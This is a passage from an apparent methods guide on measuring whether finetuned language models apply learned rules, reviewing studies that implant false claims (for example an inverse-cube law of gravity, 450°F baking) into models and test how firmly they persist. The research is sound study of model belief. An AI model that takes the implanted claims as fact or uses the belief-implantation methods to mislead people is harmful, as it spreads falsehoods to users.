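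The model also learned habits from the chats that were not among the traits. In an early version, many chats showed the assistant asking for clarification of vague requests. Each chat was reasonable by itself, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" In a later version, the researchers removed chats that opened with emotional reassurance, and the share of the model's replies that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. Its score on a test of whether it encourages delusions hardly changed.

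## Did the model fail to transfer the rule, or could it never do the task?

A model may fail as Aardvark just because it hasn't learned a country's calling code. Comparing it with a control model won't reveal this, because the control probably hasn't learned the code either. The experimenter also needs to compare the model's score with a *ceiling*, its score on the same questions when the prompt includes the description of the rule. If the model fails even then, its failure without the description isn't evidence about transfer.

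### Models that fail with the rule in front of them

When Berglund and colleagues put the instruction in the prompt, smaller models still did worse than larger ones. So part of the difference between Ada's 10% and GPT-3-175B's 37% after finetuning probably comes from how well each model can do the task at all. Suppose Ada scored 15% with the instruction in the prompt and GPT-3-175B scored 90% (both numbers are invented). Ada's finetuned score would then be two thirds of its prompted score, while GPT-3-175B's would be about two fifths. In the real data, this ratio followed no consistent pattern across model sizes, so we can't tell from this experiment whether larger models are better at transfer itself.

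In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a sharper divide between small and large models. They wrote 75 invented news items with five multiple-choice questions each. One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and one of its questions is to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters struggled to answer the questions even when the news was in the prompt. Models with 3 to 32 billion parameters did well with the news in the prompt but poorly after plain finetuning on it. A low score after finetuning is therefore evidence of failed transfer only for the larger models.

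An experimenter can also screen out impossible tasks in advance. When Berglund and colleagues repeated their main experiment with other tasks, they first dropped the ones Curie did badly on when the instruction was in the prompt. The results therefore apply only to tasks that are fairly easy for Curie, and some of these may still be too hard for Ada.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, measured restating, the ceiling and application together. They trained language models from scratch on codebooks, tables that give a replacement for each of 40 symbols. Some training texts gave a codebook's definition, others showed a string and its encoded version, and others did both. For certain codebooks, some symbols never appeared in the encoding examples, only in the definitions. The trained models could recite the definitions, and they could encode strings of the held-out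 symbols when the definition was in the prompt. When it wasn't, they scored close to zero. The models knew the rule and could do the task, but they failed to use the rule from memory.

A low ceiling may reflect a gap in the model's training rather than the difficulty of the task. In the same study, other models had to reverse facts of the form "X contains Y", with the original fact in the prompt. They did very well if their training included texts that gave a fact in both directions. Models trained without such texts got only about 12% right, apparently because they had never learned to use a fact from the prompt in this way.

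### The same facts in the prompt or in training

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same information given by finetuning or in the prompt. The main dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects. It kept the real relations between them but used nonsense words for the categories and their properties. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The finetuning data had 2,200 short documents. The prompt contained a random eighth of these, because the documents overlapped and the model did worse with longer prompts.

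They scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave it, without showing the model the list of answers. The wrong answers were true of other categories, so the model couldn't rule them out just for being the wrong kind of word.

| Test | What the model reads | What it has to infer | Advantage of the prompt over finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Gruds are a type of abmes | The same fact in other words | Some |
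| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds | Larger |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes, and abmes are rony | Gruds are rony | Larger |
| Held-out category | Only which larger category it belongs to | Everything that follows from this | Minimal |

The last row shows why a ceiling is useful. The finetuned model did badly on held-out categories, but the model also did badly with the documents in its prompt, so the first result alone doesn't show that transfer failed.

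The researchers also used a set of one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. Each sentence began with the name, and the model had to pick which of four names fitted a description. It was almost always right with the whole dataset in the prompt, but almost always wrong after finetuning, although guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. For other celebrities, the training data had also put the description first, and the finetuned model always preferred those names because it had been trained to produce them. The score therefore reflects this preference as well as missing knowledge, and it might have been nearer to chance if none of those names had been among the wrong options.

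Experimenters can also use the prompt to improve the training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse single sentences, and work out what each document implied given all the others. Adding these inferences to the finetuning data raised scores throughout, often above those from the prompt. Park and colleagues had their models write questions about each news item and answer them with the item in the prompt. For larger models, finetuning on these questions and answers nearly closed the gap to the prompt in mathematics and coding. But when each training text also repeated the news item before the question, almost all the benefit disappeared. The researchers think the answers were then so easy to predict that the model had little to learn from them.

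Some of these gains may come from writing the test answers into the training data. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and two invented structures of 350 categories each. They finetuned the model on both structures but added inferences about only the first. On the second, the added inferences gave no measurable improvement over ordinary finetuning. For Pangolin, such inferences could include a weather question answered in German, which is a demonstration, so the score would no longer measure transfer from the description alone.

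Chaudhry and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, again with questions about the first structure only. This skill did carry over to the second. On syllogisms, the model scored nearly as well as it did with the documents in the prompt, so the finetuning had stored much of what it needed. On reversals that it couldn't reach through other facts, it still did much worse than with the documents. In one successful attempt at a similar task, the model named the free-diver who swam with the Kraken by recalling one invented celebrity after another and checking each description, which works only if the right name comes up.

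### What the prompt supplies besides the rule

With the description in the prompt, the model doesn't have to remember the rule, but it gets other help too. The word "German" is close to the question and may trigger a German reply by itself. The description's position also suggests that it is relevant, whereas a finetuned model has to recall the Pangolin text from everything it trained on. Finally, a sentence in the prompt looks like an instruction, which developers train assistants to follow, while the same sentence in a training document is only a statement about Pangolin.

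One item in *New News* reports that an astrophysicist has found an artificial signal from another civilisation, and it is paired with the question "Are we alone in the universe?" The intended answer is obvious when the news appears directly above the question. After finetuning, the model has to recall the news without seeing it and favour it over the many pretraining texts in which nobody has found such a signal. It might be able to recall the item well and still answer from the pretraining texts.

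An experimenter can remove some of this help. The prompt that Berglund and colleagues used for their ceiling didn't mention Pangolin, so the model didn't have to connect a name with a rule. To match the finetuned test more closely, an experimenter could keep the usual Pangolin prompt and put all seven chatbots' descriptions before it. But longer prompts and unfamiliar words can lower the ceiling for reasons unrelated to the rule. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the score from the prompt fell significantly.

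The prompt used to test whether the model can do the task shouldn't contain a worked answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B requests that required it to call the right software tool. It succeeded 42% of the time without help and 100% of the time when the prompt included an expert's response to the same request. The researchers read 50 of the model's reasoning traces and found them all valid, so it may not have been merely copying. Even so, such a score would be too high a ceiling for a model given only a description of the rule, because that model still has to work out the answer.

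The experimenter also has to choose whether to measure the ceiling on the original model or the finetuned one. Park and colleagues found that finetuning on a news item often made a model worse at answering questions with that item in the prompt, though longer training often reversed this. If finetuning has done this damage, the original model will have the higher ceiling, and only the gap measured from that ceiling will include the damage. Measuring both ceilings takes little extra work, since neither requires more training.

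A score below the ceiling can mean either that the model failed to store the description or that it stored the description but failed to retrieve it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the same invented facts, all written as "The capital of X is Y." One copy had earlier been trained on other capitals in five formats, such as questions and short labels, and the other only on plain statements of them. Both completed the trained sentence almost perfectly. After "- Capital of X:", a format new to both, the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second 0.0%. The second copy had stored the facts but couldn't retrieve them in that format.

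### Transfer as a share of the possible gain

The floor and the ceiling together give the *transfer share*, the part of the possible gain that the finetuned model achieved:

$$\text{transfer share} = \frac{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

A share of 0 means that the description added nothing, and a share of 1 means that training on it worked as well as reading it in the prompt. (The earlier correction for guessing has the same form, with the guessing rate as the floor and 100% as the ceiling.)

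In an invented example, an experimenter finetunes a model on descriptions of 40 chatbots. The model passes 96% of the restating tests but only 31% of the application tests. With the description in the prompt, it passes 77% of the same application tests. So out of every 100 application questions, it fails 69 after finetuning and 23 with the description in the prompt. If those 23 are among the 69, a third of the failures after finetuning aren't failures to transfer the rule.

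The share also depends on the choice of floor:

| Comparison model | Floor | Calculation | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model before finetuning | 2% | 29 / 75 | 39% |
| Trained on the same data without the descriptions | 8% | 23 / 69 | 33% |
| Trained on the same words in a different claim | 20% | 11 / 57 | 19% |

The first share is twice the last, even though both use the same finetuned model and ceiling. The 19% is the best estimate of how much the content of the descriptions contributed. A reader who sees only "a transfer share of 39%" can't work this out, so experimenters should always publish the separate scores.

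The share becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the floor. With a floor of 8%, a finetuned score of 10% and a ceiling of 14%, the share is again 33%, but the finetuned score is now only 2 points above the floor. If it were 2 points higher by chance, the share would double to 67%. The same problem affects shares for single rules, where a floor of 10%, a finetuned score of 16% and a ceiling of 12% give 300%. It's safer to average the scores over all the rules before dividing.

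*Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to mathematical training, using the model's score with a worked solution in the prompt as the ceiling. The model already solved 89.6% of 800 problems, and the worked solutions added only 3.9 points. Careless mistakes on eight easy problems would therefore lower a trained model's score by one point, about a quarter of the possible gain. On the 116 problems that the model didn't always solve, the solutions added 26.9 points. Limiting the test to these problems removes the noise from the easy ones, but it may introduce a bias, because the study used the same attempts to choose the problems and to measure the floor. The model might solve some of the problems it failed by bad luck if it tried again, so the true floor is probably higher. Measuring the floor with new attempts after choosing the problems would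 avoid this bias.

The share can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative if finetuning lowers the score, as in the celebrity test. It exceeds 1 if the finetuned model scores above the ceiling, which happened when Lampinen and colleagues added inferences to the training data. It also happened without the added inferences on some tests of a smaller Gemini model, which made poor use of long prompts. A share above 1 may therefore reflect a low ceiling rather than excellent transfer.

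### How certain is the result?

Suppose the 40 rules in the invented example had 25 questions each. If the 1,000 answers were independent, the standard error of the 31% score (its typical distance from the score that unlimited data would give) would be about 1.5 points. But the answers for one rule aren't independent, because a model that answers in German once as Pangolin is likely to do so again.

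Let *k* be the number of rules, *m* the number of questions per rule and *p* the score. Let *ρ* be the correlation between answers for the same rule, which is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if the model always passes or always fails each rule. Then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{km}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

When *ρ* is 0.3, the last bracket is 8.2 and the standard error rises to about 4.2 points. The 1,000 questions then give only about as much precision as 122 independent ones.

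| Rules | Questions per rule | Total questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 4.2 points |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 4.1 points |
| 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 3.0 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 points |

Doubling the questions per rule barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 4.0 points with unlimited questions about the same 40 rules. Adding rules reduces it much more. The best design here has five questions per rule, although that is too few to say much about any single rule.

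Real experiments can be more clustered than this. GPT-3-175B's scores on the seven chatbots ranged from 0% for Pangolin to 100% for Quokka. If we treat the 700 questions as independent, the standard error of its 37% average is about 1.8 points. If we treat the seven chatbots as a sample of rules in general, the spread between their scores gives a standard error of about 15 points. Berglund and colleagues' error bars for such averages show variation across three finetuning runs, so they don't include this uncertainty.

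The transfer share is calculated from three scores, so the error in each affects it. In the invented example, with the 8% floor and the same correlation throughout, the 33% share would have a standard error of about 7 points if the three errors were independent. They usually aren't, because all three scores come from the same rules. To allow for this, the experimenter can draw 40 rules at random from the original 40, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the share from the scores for those rules. Doing this several thousand times shows how much the share depends on which rules were in the test.

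None of this accounts for chance differences between training runs. A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the texts, and a different seed produces a different model from the same data. Yang and colleagues trained one setup with three seeds and tested each model on 30 competition problems. Compared with the untrained model, the scores changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 percentage points. Part of that spread came from randomness in the answers, since the untrained model itself scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three tests.

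A seed can shift the scores for all the rules together, so adding rules doesn't remove this error. If the invented model's score typically varied by 5 points from seed to seed, a single run would have a total standard error of about 6.5 points, and averaging five runs would reduce it to about 4.8. The control model also needs repeated runs, since its seed affects the floor. Jang and colleagues trained both of their models with eight seeds and compared them in pairs, so a reader can check whether the difference appears in every pair.

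## How far from the training text should an application test be?

The most obvious way for a model to use the rule is to reply in German as Pangolin, but it could also use the rule less directly. If asked to write a job advertisement for people to check Pangolin's replies, it should ask for German speakers. If asked to estimate how many of Latent's customers live in Austria, it should give a higher number than it would for a company with an English-speaking chatbot. A model might reply in German and still advertise for English speakers, so a single application test measures use at only one distance from the training text.

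A test's distance from the training text depends on how many steps of reasoning separate the rule from the answer, and on how closely the task resembles the training text in topic and format. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the same claims at several distances to measure how deeply a model believes a false claim that researchers have implanted in it. They define belief as using the claim in related tasks, keeping to it when challenged, and representing it internally much as the model represents true statements.

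### Twenty-four false claims

The researchers sorted their claims by how plausible a model would find them before training.

| Group | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
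| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The groups are rough, since "egregious" covers both the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, and the claim that some honeybees break the sound barrier. The probability that the untrained model gave to the false option in a two-option question predicted how well a claim took hold better than the groups did, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most measures.

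For each claim, the researchers used a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The detail helps to settle awkward questions, such as whether an inverse-cube law would change the length of the year. They then implanted the claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.
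- **Direct editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changes selected weights so that a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to "450F" instead of "350F". The researchers broke each description into many single-sentence edits.
- **Synthetic document finetuning.** The model trained on 40,000 machine-written documents, about 20 million tokens in all, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Hu and colleagues used the same general method for their documents about reward hacking.

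The baking claim counts as a rule here because it determines what to do in many cases, unlike the claims about single events. Slocum and colleagues also note that they tested isolated facts, not norms, so their results are only indirect evidence about rules of conduct.

### From an oven to a maintenance budget

Three tests measured how widely the model used a claim. For the baking claim, they looked like this:

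| Test | Example | Why the claim matters |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe | The model has to choose a temperature |
| Causal consequence | Describe heat-related safety procedures for a commercial bakery | Hotter ovens call for more precautions |
| Rough estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment | Temperature affects how long an oven lasts |

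Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the true one.

After prompting or synthetic document finetuning, the model used most claims in all three tests, though it was less consistent about egregious claims in practical tasks. Direct editing did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest.

Finetuning's success on practical tasks is notable because the tasks came with tools and requirements, unlike the training documents. But the tasks may still have been close to the documents in topic. A collection of 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F probably includes some recipes, and a recipe demonstrates how to apply the claim. A task about the bakery's maintenance budget is a better test of whether the model can extend the claim to something the documents didn't cover.

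The choice of distance can change an experiment's conclusion. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At the low end, the documents were paraphrases of one description. Greater variety made little difference when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but it greatly improved scores on the wider tests. An experimenter who asked only direct questions would have concluded that paraphrases were enough.

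### Mentioning a claim without using it

A distant question is easier than it looks if the judge gives credit for mentioning the claim. One of the subtle claims was that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. The paper's appendix includes three models' estimates of yearly tuition revenue from graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance.

The prompted model cited the invented effect as a reason for interest in such programmes, then multiplied 23 programmes by 20 students by $50,000 to get $23 million. The directly edited model never mentioned the effect and estimated $23.4 million, so citing the effect didn't visibly change the prompted model's result. The finetuned model also cited the effect and estimated $66 million, but we can't tell from a single answer whether the effect raised the figure.

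Comparing the numbers themselves would be a stronger test. Let *E* be a model's estimate. Across many questions and attempts, the experimenter can compute

$$S = \operatorname{mean}(\log_{10} E_{\text{trained}}) - \operatorname{mean}(\log_{10} E_{\text{control}})$$

A value of 0.3 means that the trained model's estimates are typically about twice the control model's. The experimenter should decide beforehand whether the claim ought to raise or lower each estimate. For the baking claim, a suitable control would be a model trained on the same documents with 350°F in place of 450°F.

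### Why the training included ordinary web pages

Finetuning a model on thousands of documents about one subject makes it mention that subject in unrelated answers. For example, Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on documents giving a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won the backing of a US government advisory committee. When they asked the model what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, it mentioned Relyvrio.

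This habit would inflate an application score. A model that mentions 450°F whenever it can will also mention it in an answer about bakery safety, and a judge may conclude that the model worked out a consequence of the claim.

To reduce stray mentions, the researchers mixed in the web pages so that the model also trained on text about other things. They also put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document, but didn't train the model to produce the tag. The model could then learn to bring up the subject after the tag rather than everywhere. These steps cut stray mentions substantially, but the finetuned models still mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

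An experimenter should therefore measure stray mentions alongside the application score, just as a Pangolin experiment should count German replies to prompts that don't mention Pangolin. It would also help to measure how often a model uses the true fact in prompts equally far from the training text. Suppose the untrained model mentions baking temperatures in 30 out of 100 maintenance estimates. If the finetuned model does so in 70, it isn't using 450°F the way it uses ordinary knowledge, and is probably bringing up baking too often.

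### Physics problems and proofreading

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the models would stick to the claims under pressure. In one test, the system prompt stated that the model had just been finetuned on something false and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find what was false in a passage that agreed with the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns.

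Models often abandoned claims implanted by prompting. When told that it had learned something false, the prompted model correctly said that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment, while the finetuned model still reported that it had passed by 52% to 48%. Most claims implanted by finetuning persisted under all three kinds of pressure, but the egregious ones were less stable. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens didn't help much either, and the model rarely changed its position partway through.

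The finetuned model used a false inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The criticism shows that the model can still retrieve the true law, but it doesn't establish that the model really holds that law and gives its physics answers out of habit. The request tells the model that the text contains an error, and an inverse-cube law is the obvious candidate. To allow for this, the experimenter could ask the same model to find the error in a passage that states the inverse-square law. If the model rejects that law too, the original criticism shows little more than a tendency to find fault when asked.

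The model may have stored both laws and retrieve one or the other depending on the prompt, so neither answer has to be the real one. Someone who wants to use the model to calculate orbits should rely on the results from the physics problems, while someone who wants it to check a textbook should rely on the results from the criticism. Saying only that the model believes the inverse-cube law, or that it doesn't, would mislead one of them.

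When a model abandons a trained claim after seeing contrary evidence, the result is also hard to interpret. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the finetuned models abandoned many of the false claims. But when the search returned the false account, the model that had not been finetuned accepted many of the false claims, even though it had known the true facts. For most kinds of claim, the two effects were about equally strong. The test therefore measures how readily a model follows its search results as much as what it learned in training.

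The finetuned model may also be only playing along. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) draws on a similar distinction by the philosopher David Chalmers, between a model that plays a role and one that has realised it. Slocum and colleagues compared their finetuned models with a model told to pretend a claim was true, in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. The pretending model gave up the subtle claims and the claims about earlier events much more readily than the finetuned models did, which suggests that the finetuned models weren't just pretending about those.

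### What the internal probes add

The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. After prompting or finetuning, the probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But models that had been prompted with the claims still abandoned them when challenged, so passing this test doesn't guarantee that a claim will last.

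In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to pick out the false ones. The probes identified most of them but missed all the claims about later events and three of the five about earlier ones. Even when a probe identifies a claim as false, the model may not disbelieve it. The synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probes partly relied on this difference.

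### How the scoring changes the rates

The judge could call an answer ambiguous, and the researchers then left it out. Let *F* be the number of answers that fit the false claim, *T* the number that fit the truth, and *U* the number that fit neither clearly. The published rate and the rate over all answers are

$$R_{\text{kept}} = \frac{F}{F+T}, \qquad R_{\text{all}} = \frac{F}{F+T+U}$$

If 20 answers out of 100 use 450°F, 10 use 350°F and 70 mention neither, the rate for 450°F is 67% when the 70 are dropped and 20% when they are counted. Dropping such answers raises the rate unless there are none to drop or none that fit the claim. The increase is largest where a claim is only loosely relevant, because more answers won't mention it. This could make a model look better at distant tests than it is.

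The tests also differed in how they scored answers that didn't mention the false facts. For causal consequences, the judge was instructed to generally count such answers as fitting the truth. For rough estimates, an answer had to contain an explicit detail from the true world, such as 350°F, to count as fitting it. The same 100 answers could therefore score about 20% as consequences and about 67% as estimates, so comparing the two rates won't show whether estimates are harder for the model.

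Dropping answers from the calculation can also make training look *less* effective. When the researchers asked openly about events after the training data ended, the untrained model declined to answer about 50% of the time and the finetuned model about 20%. Suppose 80% of the untrained model's remaining answers fit the false claim, compared with 95% of the finetuned model's (both figures are invented). The gain is 15 points among answered questions, but 36 points among all questions (from 40% to 76%). Publishing *F*, *T* and *U* for each model would let readers calculate either gain.

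The floor for these claims could well be as high as 80%. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria in December 2024, and paired that one with the false claim that the uprising had failed. An untrained model might well assign the false claim a higher probability than the truth. A high rate after finetuning would therefore exaggerate what the model learned from the documents. Subtracting the floor corrects for this, but a claim that starts at 80% can rise by only 20 points, however well the training works.

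The judge's instructions also bias the score. For consequences and estimates, they required specific details from the false world. A finetuned model that recommends thicker gloves because ovens run hotter in that world, but never says "450°F", would get no credit. This lowers the score for the unstated use that a distant test is meant to find. A model that repeats names and figures from the documents is likely to get credit even if it doesn't use them in its reasoning, which raises the score. Subtracting the untrained model's score removes little of this inflation, because that model has never seen those names and figures. People could mark a sample of the answers separately for use and for mention to estimate the size of both errors.

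### A claim that stays in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to accept whatever claim appears in a marked field of its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 facts, mostly false, and placed the relevant fact before each document. They then put new false claims in the field and compared the results with those of 25 models that had each learned one claim through ordinary synthetic document finetuning.

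Any success here depends on a claim in the prompt, so it isn't out-of-context transfer. But the comparison helps show what storing a claim in the weights adds. On consequences and estimates, the single model used most kinds of claim nearly as often as the separately finetuned models did. On practical tasks, it more often named the prompt as its source, which counts as a failure in the study.

The difference was clearer when the false claim was challenged. When a question assumed the true fact, the separately finetuned models kept to the false claim more often in every group. Sutradhar and Roger also ran conversations in which the user twice insisted that the claim was wrong. On 80 claims, the original Qwen3-8B still asserted the false claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the newly trained model did so in 47%. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt as a source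 raised the new model's rate to 55%. In the main comparison, both versions of the new model kept to the false claim less often than the separately finetuned models.

A conversation counted as a success only if the model asserted the claim at both the start and the end, so the 47% success rate doesn't separate failing to assert the claim at the start from abandoning it later. If the model had asserted the claim at the start of 60% of conversations, it would have abandoned it in only about a fifth of those. The 55% is even harder to trust because the reinforcement learning rewarded the model for acting on a claim without naming its source, which is the same behavior the study's main measure counts. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without holding the claim any more firmly.

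These results also show that a prompted model's score is not always an upper bound. Putting a description in the prompt may give the best score a model can reach on an ordinary task, but not on a test of whether the model keeps to the claim under pressure.

### Choosing the distance

Tests with the same name can differ in how far they are from the training text. Sutradhar and Roger used the same three test names as Slocum and colleagues, but one of their causal questions gave the model the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995 and asked how old the company was. That takes one subtraction, far less reasoning than the question about a bakery's maintenance budget. One of their rough-estimate questions used an invented discovery of a planet orbiting the star Proxima Centauri and asked how long a probe travelling at 20% of the speed of light would take to reach it. The model answered 21.25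 years, which follows from the star's real distance of 4.25 light years. The answer would have been the same without the false claim, but the judge counted it as a success.

For each question, an experimenter can write down the steps from the rule to the correct answer, and the answer that a model without the rule should give. If the two answers are the same, the question doesn't test the rule. The experimenter can then group the questions by number of steps and score each group separately.

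How far the test questions should be from the training text depends on what the model will be used for. If a company only wants Pangolin to answer its customers in German, questions from customers are far enough. If it also wants the model to plan Pangolin's launch, it should test whether the model plans to hire German-speaking staff, budget for German documentation and launch in countries where people can read the replies.
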